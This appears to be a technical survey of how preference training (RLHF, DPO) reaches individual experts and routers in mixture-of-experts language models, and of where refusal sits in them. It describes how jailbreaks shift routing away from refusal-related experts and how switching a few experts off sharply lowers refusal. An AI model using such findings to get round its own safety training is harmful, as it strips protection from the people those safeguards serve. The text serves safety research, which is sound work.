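# Preference training of individual experts in mixture-of-experts language models

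## What is an expert, and what would it mean to align one?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and runs only part of itself for each token. It contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and an even smaller network, called the router, which selects a few experts for each token. A dense model, the older design, uses every parameter for every token. MoE models let developers add parameters without adding much computation per token, and many widely used systems now have this design. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, Llama 4, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Mixtral among them.

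Before release, developers train a language model to follow instructions and to refuse requests for harmful help. The usual methods use people's preferences between pairs of answers to adjust the whole network at once. *SAFEX* (2025), an analysis of safety in several MoE models, describes the existing methods as designed mostly for dense models. That leaves open what such training does to a network made of thousands of separable parts, and whether developers could aim it at some or all of those parts. Both answers depend first on what an expert is. The name is badly misleading because it suggests a small chatbot with a speciality.

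### Inside one layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's representation on its own. An MoE model splits the feed-forward step into experts. Take Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it 48 layers of 128 experts, so 6,144 experts in all, with 8 active per layer for each token. For one token in one layer, the computation runs as Dai, Deng and colleagues set it out in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024):

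1. The token arrives as a hidden state $x$, a list of 2,048 numbers. It encodes the token together with whatever the attention steps have brought in from the surrounding text.
2. The router holds one list of 2,048 numbers for each expert. It takes the dot product of $x$ with each list, which gives 128 scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.
3. The layer keeps the eight highest scores. The other 120 experts do not run for this token.
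4. The eight scores become gate weights, the numbers that multiply the experts' outputs. Qwen3 first rescales them to sum to one. If the eight hold 0.4 of the total between them and one expert holds 0.1, that expert's gate weight is 0.25. Other models, such as OLMoE, use the scores as they are.
5. Each selected expert turns the same $x$ into a new list of 2,048 numbers. The layer multiplies each list by its gate weight, adds the lists together, and adds the result back onto $x$.

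Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router selects. With $S_j$ for the shared experts, $E_i$ for the routed ones, $g_i$ for the gate weights and $T(x)$ for the set the router selected, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_j S_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first sum is empty. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It produces nothing resembling language before this step.

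The experts are small and numerous. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists the inner width of a Qwen3-30B-A3B expert as 768, which with three weight matrices gives about 4.7 million parameters. The model's 6,144 experts together hold about 29 billion, nearly all of the 30.5 billion parameters that *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports for the model. The routers, which select the experts that run, hold about 12.6 million in total, or about 0.04% of the model's parameters.

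The number of possible selections is large by design. Dai and colleagues split each expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, keeping computation constant. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows 4.4 billion. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 8 of 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations, and the model makes such a selection 48 times per token.

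Dai and colleagues introduced shared experts in the same paper to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Developers have not settled on whether shared experts help. The Qwen team dropped them for Qwen3, while the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) found that models without one tended to underperform and that a second added little. The later Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one again, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Whether a model has a shared expert matters for safety training because it is the only kind of expert certain to run on a harmful request. The table gives the layout of eight models, and its last column is calculated from the two columns before the shared-expert column.

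| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Possible selections in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 35,960 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 1 | 487,635 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 4.4 billion |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 64 | 8 | 1 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 trillion |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 | 1.4 trillion |
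| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 1 | 410 trillion |

### Refusal, and how researchers measure it

A refusal is a response that declines a harmful request. A jailbreak prompt rewords a harmful request or adds text around it so that a model that would refuse the plain version answers it. Researchers give a model a set of harmful requests, either plain or as jailbreaks, and report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share the model answers, so a lower rate is safer. Some papers use a measure where higher is safer, such as the harmlessness rate in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

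A fall in ASR is hard to interpret without also measuring over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR but be useless. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test for it, with 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts.

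ASR figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Another model usually judges the responses, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that different judges can give different ASRs for the same responses. For example, if 10% of answers are truly harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones, the measured ASR will be 18%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also criticises test sets that count harmless requests as harmful. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judge against human annotators, and one rise in ASR on Qwen1.5-MoE shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 13.6. Differences within one paper, measured with the same judge and prompts, are more trustworthy than differences between papers.

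### From human preferences to a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the observation that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used on GPT-3, a dense model. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Contractors preferred the outputs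 of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

The last step has a brake. A language model that chases a reward without limit drifts into text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the network as it stood before the reinforcement learning began. For a request $q$ and an answer $a$, training maximises

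$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(q,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference model, KL measures how far the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result: the best possible model under the objective above gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a normalising constant. Turned round, this means that a model's own probabilities imply a reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. A standard model of human choice, due to Bradley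 and Terry, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. With $a^+$ for the preferred answer, $a^-$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid q)}\right)\right].$$

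For safety training, $a^+$ is typically a refusal and $a^-$ a harmful answer to the same request. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the refusal $e^2$ times more likely and the harmful answer $e^3$ times less likely, the bracket is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss depends on how the model has moved relative to the reference, which lets DPO limit drift as RLHF does without computing a separate penalty. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round affect its parameters most.

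Some released models do not go through these steps themselves. The Qwen team ran reinforcement learning only on its largest models. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, the running example, by distillation, first on answers from larger Qwen3 models and then by matching a larger model's token probabilities on text that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written. Any preference training it received therefore came mostly through its teachers, and one of the two possible teachers in the second phase, Qwen3-32B, is dense.

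### Three things "aligning an expert" can mean

The DPO loss has no term for individual experts. It uses the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B help produce each of those. Generating a 200-token answer takes 76,800 expert runs in that model, not counting the prompt, while the human label records only which answer is better. Each expert maps a vector of 2,048 numbers to another vector of the same size. It has no vocabulary and writes no text that people could compare, so preference data for a single expert inside such a model cannot exist.

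An expert contributes to the model's computation by adding a vector to the hidden state. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite earlier work that traces refusal to a single direction in a model's hidden states. On that account, an expert supports refusal if the vector it adds on a harmful request moves the hidden state in that direction. Training could aim for this in three ways.

**Expert-restricted alignment** still computes the loss from the whole model's answer, but trains only some experts and freezes everything else. Liang and colleagues select the experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests, then train only those experts to produce refusals, with the router fixed. Their loss rewards the text of a refusal directly and uses no preference pairs. Afterwards, they freeze the experts and adjust the router. Meng and colleagues instead apply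 DPO to LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons, on the shared experts only. The adapters made up 0.06% to 0.25% of the parameters in the four models they trained.

**A trainer can control which experts run during training**, for instance by switching some off or varying the selection, and still require the model to refuse. Otherwise, the router sends harmful requests to the experts it already favours, and the loss corrects those. With the intervention, experts that never had to contribute to refusal now have to. *MESA* (ICML 2026) is a milder intervention. It looks for the experts that can take on refusal with the least downside, then trains the router to send harmful requests to them. This spreads refusal to more experts, but not to all of them.

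**Some methods train experts inside separate models and then join them.** Here "expert" has a different meaning. *MidPO* (2025) trains one expert on safety preferences and another on helpfulness preferences, then freezes both and trains a router to weight them. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) allows either fully independent models or separate output heads on a common base, with a gate that mixes them according to the input. These separately aligned experts produce their own answers, which people can compare, so the objection about vectors does not apply. A good result with two such experts is weak evidence about aligning the 6,144 feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though researchers describe both as aligning experts.

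### Why anyone would want refusal in every expert

Which experts run depends on the hidden state, which depends on the wording of the request. *SAFEX* found that jailbreak versions of a harmful request activated a noticeably different set of experts from the plain version, and that refusal relied on a small subset of experts. If a model refuses only when certain experts run, it may answer a harmful prompt that activates others. Testing cannot cover every combination of experts. Even if each token of a 500-token answer used a new combination, trying every combination in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take nearly three billion answers. If refusal were built into every expert, it would matter much less which ones ran.

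*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite design to its extreme. Its experts learn harmful knowledge on purpose, and it relies on the router to combine them into safe answers. The paper describes safety as "one routing choice away from collapse". The system is safe with the router, but without it the individual experts reach a mean safety score of 2.8%.

Not all 6,144 experts necessarily need refusal training. Each layer adds the outputs of eight experts, so a few that push strongly towards refusal can outweigh several that have little effect either way, and a later layer may make up for what an earlier one misses. An expert that no harmful request can reach does not need the training, though this is hard to prove for any given expert. In models that have a shared expert, it is a more efficient place to train refusal because it runs whatever the routing. Experts that handle chemistry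 or computer code also handle harmless questions about them, so over-refusal will rise if each of them pushes towards refusal whenever a request slightly resembles a harmful one. How much of the network needs refusal training therefore depends on how far a prompt alone can change the routing, which researchers have to measure for each model.

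## What does a preference loss teach each expert?

How many experts need extra refusal training depends partly on what ordinary training already teaches them. The DPO loss compares whole answers and affects each expert only through a gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each of the expert's parameters increased slightly. This gradient has an exact formula, so some questions about what an expert learns can be answered without running an experiment.

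### From the loss to one expert

Let $m$ be the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. It equals $\beta$ times the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred answer $a^+$ and the rejected answer $a^-$. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so only the model in training contributes a gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

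$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid q) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid q)\big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the same for every token in both answers and every parameter in the model. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that equal coefficients do not give equal gradients, because each token's contribution also depends on the text before it and on the parameters it passes through.

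In an MoE model, it depends on the routing too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the gradient for one token in one layer. Summed over all positions $t$ in the request and the answer, it gives expert $i$

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \log\pi_\theta(a\mid q) = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in T(x_t)} g_i(x_t)\, J_i(x_t)^\top \delta_t.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the direction in which a change to the layer's output at position $t$ would raise the answer's probability fastest, and $J_i$ describes how the expert's output changes with its parameters. The sum covers only positions where the router selected the expert. For one token in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 120 of the 128 experts therefore get a gradient of exactly zero. Each of the other eight gets a gradient multiplied by its gate weight, so the multiplier is eight times as large for an expert with a gate weight of 0.4 as for one with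 0.05.

A preference loss also trains the experts that run on the request. Both answers follow the same request, and the model processes text from left to right, so the request goes through the same experts with the same gate weights in both cases. Those experts receive gradients from both the preferred and the rejected answer. They include the experts that run on the request's last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Routing can differ between the two answers only once their words differ.

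### What reaches the router

The router's parameters affect the loss through the gate weights. In a model like Qwen3, which rescales the selected weights to sum to one, Jin and colleagues' derivation gives the score $z_j$ of a selected expert the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)}{\partial z_j} = g_j\,\delta^\top\big(E_j(x) - \bar{E}(x)\big),$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the weighted average output of the selected experts. On a preferred answer, DPO raises the scores of experts whose outputs help that answer more than the average does. On a rejected answer, the sign flips, and experts that make the harmful text less likely gain weight.

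These gradients sum to zero across the eight selected experts, so each token shifts weight among experts that already run. If an unselected expert would have produced a better refusal, the gradient does not raise its score, because the model never computed its output. That expert can still enter the selection if a selected expert's score drops below its own, but the gradient does not favour the better of two unselected experts. OLMoE does not rescale its gate weights, so the softmax gives unselected experts' scores a gradient too. That gradient depends on the selected experts' outputs and also gives no information about what the unselected experts would have produced.

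DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method, closes this gap by running every expert during training and treating the selection as if it were smooth. It is slower than ordinary fine-tuning. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 363 seconds with DenseMixer on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, against 153 with ordinary fine-tuning, and notes that the approximation biases the gradients.

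Training can therefore enlarge $m$ by changing what the experts compute or by changing which ones run. The second route can produce an alignment shortcut, in which harmful answers become rarer but the experts that produce them are unchanged. The formula does not show how much of the margin will come from each route, since that depends on the model and the data.

### Why the signal fades

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every pair starts training with a margin of zero and a factor $\sigma(-m)$ of one half. As the margin grows, the factor falls to 0.27 at $m = 1$, 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.018 at $m = 4$. A pair at $m = 4$ counts for about a twenty-eighth of what it did at first.

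Small changes to each token's probability can produce a margin of 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, that margin requires the log-probabilities of the two answers to move apart by 40. If each answer has 100 tokens, it is enough to make every token in the refusal 22% more likely and every token in the harmful answer 18% less likely.

The margin depends on the whole model's output. If the attention layers and a few experts have already raised it to 4 on some pair, the gradient for every other expert that ran on that pair is also multiplied by 0.018, whether or not that expert has learned anything about refusal. This follows from the chain rule and holds for any architecture, but it matters more in an MoE model because the experts that produced the margin may not run on the next prompt.

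A toy calculation shows how unevenly a preference loss can train two experts, A and B, that run on the same tokens with gate weights 0.4 and 0.05. The margin is the sum of each expert's movement towards refusal multiplied by its gate weight. Under plain gradient descent from zero, each expert moves in proportion to its gate weight, so B moves an eighth as far as A. B's movement also has a smaller weight in the sum, so when the margin reaches 4, A supplies 3.94 of it and B supplies 0.06. By then, learning has almost stopped for both. If a differently worded prompt now drops A and gives B the gate weight of 0.4, the margin from B is 0.49.

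The choice of optimiser changes this result. Most trainers use Adam or a variant, as Meng and colleagues did. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a gate weight that is always small cancels out. In the toy case, A and B would move equally far, and if B took A's place, it would supply as much margin as A had. Adam would also offset much of the fade if the fade affected all pairs equally, but it cannot restore the balance between pairs. If an expert runs on both pairs the model already handles and harder ones, the harder pairs dominate its gradient, and it learns little more from the others. The common factor follows from the mathematics, but only experiments can show how far it leaves real experts undertrained.

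The fade can also help an expert, because each pair has its own margin. If the model still fails on a certain kind of request, the factor for those pairs stays near or above one half, and the experts that run on them keep getting a strong signal. The experts most at risk from the fade are those that run alongside faster-learning experts on requests the model soon refuses.

### Experts that run mainly on rejected answers

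A refusal that is already likely under the reference model can add little to the margin. If its log-probability starts at −10, it can rise by at most 10, which adds 1 to $m$ when $\beta$ is 0.1. For $m$ to reach 4, the other 3 must come from making the rejected, harmful answer less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that once the rejected answer has become very improbable, the gradient for the preferred answer vanishes along with the gradient for the rejected one. Training can therefore lose its gradient after mostly making harmful text less likely.

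If an expert runs only on later tokens of rejected answers, the preferred-answer term in its gradient is zero, so training only pushes it away from the harmful text. Making one word less likely raises the probabilities of the others in proportion to how likely they already were. Suppose that midway through a harmful answer, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the next word in the rejected text, 0.35 to a near-synonym and 0.05 to a turn back to refusal. Lowering the first word's score by 1 changes these to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.08. Most of the lost probability goes to the synonym, and the answer remains harmful.

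Such an expert has no example of a refusal to learn from, because the preferred answers do not begin with half a harmful one. It may still come to support refusal through features that its text shares with other text, or later layers may produce the refusal, but the loss does not train the expert to do so. This follows from the formula for any expert that runs only on rejected text. Finding out how many experts come close to that in practice requires counting the tokens of a preference dataset that the router sends to each expert, separately for the request and for each answer.

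Separate routing has an advantage as well. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes gradient entanglement, in which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rise or fall together because the same parameters produce both. Write $G^+$ and $G^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

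$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert G^+\rVert^2 - G^+\!\cdot G^-\big),$$

so if the two gradients overlap enough, the refusal itself becomes less likely even as the margin improves. The overlap $G^+\!\cdot G^-$ is a sum over all parameters, and an expert that runs for only one of the answers adds nothing to it. Experts that specialise in this way cannot cause entanglement, but they also never get the contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer. The attention layers, the shared experts and the routed experts that run for both answers get both.

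### How unequal the exposure can be

If the router selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, the average expert runs on 6.25% of tokens. An expert selected for only 0.5% of tokens gets 12.5 times fewer contributions to its gradient. For example, a batch of 16 pairs with 100 tokens per answer has 3,200 answer tokens. The average expert in a layer would get 200 contributions from them, and the rare one would get 16, possibly all from a single answer. A shared expert would get all 3,200.

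He and colleagues call this gradient starvation. In their formulation, an expert's expected gradient is its probability of selection multiplied by its average gradient when selected, and its expected number of updates is also proportional to that probability. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, they measured smaller gradients in routed experts than in experts they kept always active. Meng and colleagues report a weaker signal in routed experts under DPO. Adam partly offsets the difference in gradient size, but a rarely selected expert still trains on fewer examples.

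Rarely used experts can still be important. When He and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts from GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, performance fell by more than 10%. For refusal, however, the important measure is how often an expert runs on harmful requests. An expert selected on 0.5% of all tokens might run on a large share of those about chemistry, and a dataset with many chemistry pairs would then train it well. The main concern is an expert that rarely runs on the preference data but does run on some jailbreak version of a harmful request. If the router never selects that expert in training, the loss does not update its parameters, although changes in earlier layers may alter its input.

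A high count does not guarantee useful training either. Saini and colleagues counted the tokens in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs, and found that just 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of the answer text. The tokens their method treats as frequent are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks. When they kept only the frequent tokens in each answer, a reward model agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they removed those tokens instead, agreement was 61.4%. They trained dense models, so applying this result to experts is an inference. If a router sent one expert mostly commas and articles, that expert would receive many contributions with little information about which answer people preferred.

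### When the model writes its own training data

RLHF sends its signal through the same experts, but the text comes from elsewhere. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set the two objectives side by side: DPO averages over a fixed dataset of pairs, RLHF over answers that the model in training generates. The basic policy gradient, which algorithms such as PPO refine, is

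$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid q)\big],$$

where the advantage $A$ is how much better the answer scored than expected, after the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The per-expert formula still applies, with $A$ taking the place of DPO's factor. The difference is that the router now has two roles, since it selects the experts that write the answers as well as those that learn from them.

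When the model is trained on a harmful answer it wrote itself, the correction reaches the experts that helped produce that answer. DPO datasets often contain text from other models, and the experts that run on another model's harmful answer may not be the ones that would run on the model's own. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model in their recipe, but they acknowledge that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets.

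RLHF can correct only the answers that the model writes during training. If the model answers a harmful request 1% of the time and trainers sample eight answers, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one is harmful. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores each answer against the average of its group, so if all eight are refusals with the same reward, the reward gives no gradient to any expert. A router that reliably sends a request to experts that refuse therefore also keeps the other experts' answers out of the training data. DPO, by contrast, would supply the harmful answer from its dataset every time.

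RLHF systems can also credit the wrong experts. They often generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. Jin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, using lower numerical precision for generation. Small numerical differences can change which experts the router selects, and so can updates made between generation and training. An expert used to generate an answer may then get no gradient from it, while an expert that wasn't used gets one. This mismatch can also destabilise training.

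The model's output probabilities do not reliably show the problem. Jin and colleagues describe two experts that produce the same output on a given input with the same gate weight. Swapping them changes no probability but sends the whole gradient to the other expert, and the two may behave quite differently on the next prompt. One remedy, called routing replay, trains with the expert selections recorded during generation. The gradient then reaches the experts that produced the answer, but not those that only the current router would select, which are more likely to run next time. Jin and colleagues instead discard the 8% of answers whose routing has changed most. They trained on mathematics problems, so how much of the refusal signal in safety training reaches the wrong experts has yet to be measured.

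## Where does refusal sit in a sparse model?

The gradient formulas show which experts a preference loss can train, but not where refusal ends up in a finished model. To find out, researchers look for safety-critical experts, meaning experts that some test identifies as important to whether the model refuses. Papers use different tests, which often identify different experts.

### How researchers look for it

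The method that takes the least compute is to count how often the router selects each expert on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers treat the experts that run more often on harmful requests as candidates for involvement in refusal. However, how often an expert runs may have little to do with its influence. An expert could run on every harmful request and add a vector that has no effect on whether the model refuses.

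The result also depends on which tokens researchers count. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) counts only the last five tokens of each prompt. *SAFEX* also counts the tokens of the model's response, which can confuse cause and effect. Refusals tend to use similar phrases, so an expert that specialises in apologies will run often when the model refuses, even if it did not cause the refusal.

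Gradient sensitivity is an alternative to counting how often each expert runs. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) measures how strongly a model's loss responds to small changes in each expert's router parameters. This could work better than counting because, as the router gradient in the previous section suggests, an expert that runs constantly but does much the same as the others will have a small gradient.

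This measure has weaknesses too. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but switching an expert off is a large one. Siddiky and colleagues used a loss that measures how well the model predicts the prompt, which has no direct connection to refusal. They also took absolute values, so an expert that works against refusal can rank as high as one that supports it.

The most direct test is to switch experts off and count refusals again. Unlike the other two, this test shows cause and effect. However, the router replaces each disabled expert with the one that has the next-highest score, so the test measures the effect of a substitution. It can also miss an expert's role. If refusal requires at least one of two experts and either is enough, switching them off one at a time changes nothing.

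Switching experts off can also damage the model's writing. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 10. With some experts off, it refuses 70, answers 12 and writes nonsense 18 times. The refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the attack success rate has risen by only 2. A judge that checks only for harmful content will count the nonsense as refusal, and one that checks only for refusal phrases will count it as compliance. Siddiky and colleagues labelled responses by hand, with a separate category for degraded text. Marbut and colleagues gave their automated judge a similar category and found that the judge agreed with human raters on 85% of labels in a sample of 750 responses.

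### The twelve experts in SAFEX

*SAFEX* counts how often each expert runs and also switches experts off. It uses three sets of requests, which are plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless requests. Because a count from one sample could reflect chance, it draws repeated samples from each set, ranks the experts by frequency in each sample, and keeps only those that rank near the top every time. This doesn't correct for consistent bias, so an expert that runs often for a reason unrelated to safety, such as the way the requests are formatted, will still rank near the top in every sample.

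Comparing the resulting lists gives two groups. Experts that run often on both the plain and the jailbreak requests form the harm-detection group, because both sets contain the same harmful content. Experts that run often only on the plain requests form the response-control group, because the model refuses plain requests far more reliably than jailbreaks. Neither definition uses the harmless requests, so an expert that runs often on all text would be placed in the harm-detection group. This is a concern because *SAFEX* also found that harmless requests activated experts in a similar pattern to plain harmful requests.

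To test the detection group, *SAFEX* trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single expert's output. The probes did better on experts in this group than on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. A successful probe shows that an expert's output contains information about whether a prompt is harmful, but the model may not use that information to refuse, and the expert may only be passing it on from earlier layers.

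Some separate evidence supports distinguishing detection from response. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as two directions in the hidden state. It reports that jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, while the harmfulness direction remains active as the model reads the prompt, as it responds, or both. These directions belong to the hidden state as a whole, so the result does not show that different experts handle detection and response.

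For the control group, *SAFEX* switched off the experts and measured refusal of plain harmful requests. The last column of the table gives the refusal rate on jailbreak versions of those requests with every expert switched on.

| Model | Experts switched off | Share of routed experts | Refusal before | Refusal after | Refusal of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
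| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The 22% fall in refusal that *SAFEX* reports for Qwen3-30B-A3B is in percentage points. The twelve experts are among the busiest in the model, so they account for more than 0.2% of all expert runs. The June 2025 version of the paper did not compare them with twelve random experts, which would have shown how much of the fall came from general damage. The closest substitute is a test of the method without repeated sampling. It selected 15 experts, and switching them off lowered refusal by only 7 points, so the choice of experts clearly matters.

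The table also shows that jailbreaks must affect more than the twelve control experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Switching those experts off causes a fall of 22 points, less than half the 48.4-point fall that jailbreaks cause. If jailbreaks worked only by moving the model away from its control experts, the two falls should be about equal. In Mixtral they nearly are, at 19.6 points for switching the experts off and 23.8 for jailbreaks.

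*SAFEX* also compares Qwen3-30B-A3B, with all its experts active, with a dense model, Qwen3-32B. Moving from plain requests to jailbreaks lowered refusal by 48.4 percentage points in the MoE model and by 27.8 points in the dense one, from 92.6% to 64.8%. *SAFEX* attributes the gap to the architecture, but a single pair of models cannot separate architecture from size and training. The MoE model uses 3.3 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as the dense model. It may also have been distilled from Qwen3-32B, so the gap may partly reflect what it failed to learn from that model. In Mixtral, another MoE model, refusal fell by fewer points than in the dense Qwen model, though by slightly more in proportion to its lower starting rate.

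### When frequency and sensitivity disagree

*SAFEX* starts from selection frequency, as most work on safety in MoE models does. Siddiky and colleagues tested whether that is a good starting point. They ranked the routed experts of five models in two ways: by how much more often each expert was selected on 500 malicious prompts than on 500 benign ones, and by how much higher its gradient sensitivity was on the malicious prompts. They then switched off the top experts from each ranking, using five set sizes per model, and counted refusals on 100 malicious prompts not used in the ranking.

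Switching off the gradient-ranked experts removed more refusals than switching off the frequency-ranked experts in 24 of the 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random sets in all 25. The exception was the smallest set in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where switching off ten frequency-ranked experts removed four refusals and switching off ten gradient-ranked experts removed one. When Siddiky and colleagues matched the sets by the share of routing they handled instead of the number of experts, the gradient-ranked sets again removed more refusals in 24 of 25 comparisons.

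The gradient-ranked experts might have had a larger effect because they were deeper in the network, on average 68% of the way through the MoE layers compared with 51% for the frequency-ranked experts. To test this, Siddiky and colleagues built new frequency-ranked sets with the same number of experts in each layer as the gradient-ranked sets. The gradient-ranked sets still had the larger effect in 23 comparisons and tied in two. The table shows refusals per 100 prompts for the largest sets.

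| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | After, gradient ranking | After, frequency ranking in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 35 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 21 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

Frequency was a poor guide in most of these models, and in OLMoE, switching off the frequency-ranked experts made the model refuse more. None of these responses were degraded, so broken text does not explain the differences. In Mixtral, the effects of experts do not simply add up. Its refusals fell to 49 with five gradient-ranked experts off, but rose back to 56 with eleven off. Siddiky and colleagues leave the reason open.

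The 25 comparisons are weaker evidence than 25 independent tests because they come from only five models and the larger sets contain the smaller ones. The malicious and benign prompts used for ranking also came from different datasets, so both rankings may partly reflect differences in style. The rankings leave out shared experts, so they cannot show how much refusal depends on them.

Counting how often each expert is selected may fail because the models use many of the same experts for harmful and harmless requests. In each of the five models, between four and seven of the ten experts used most on malicious prompts were also among the ten used most on benign ones. Other routing probes suggest that expert selection is more closely related to a request's topic than to whether the model refuses it. If so, a chemistry question goes through much the same experts whether the model answers or refuses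 it, and the difference lies in what those experts compute, which selection counts don't measure.

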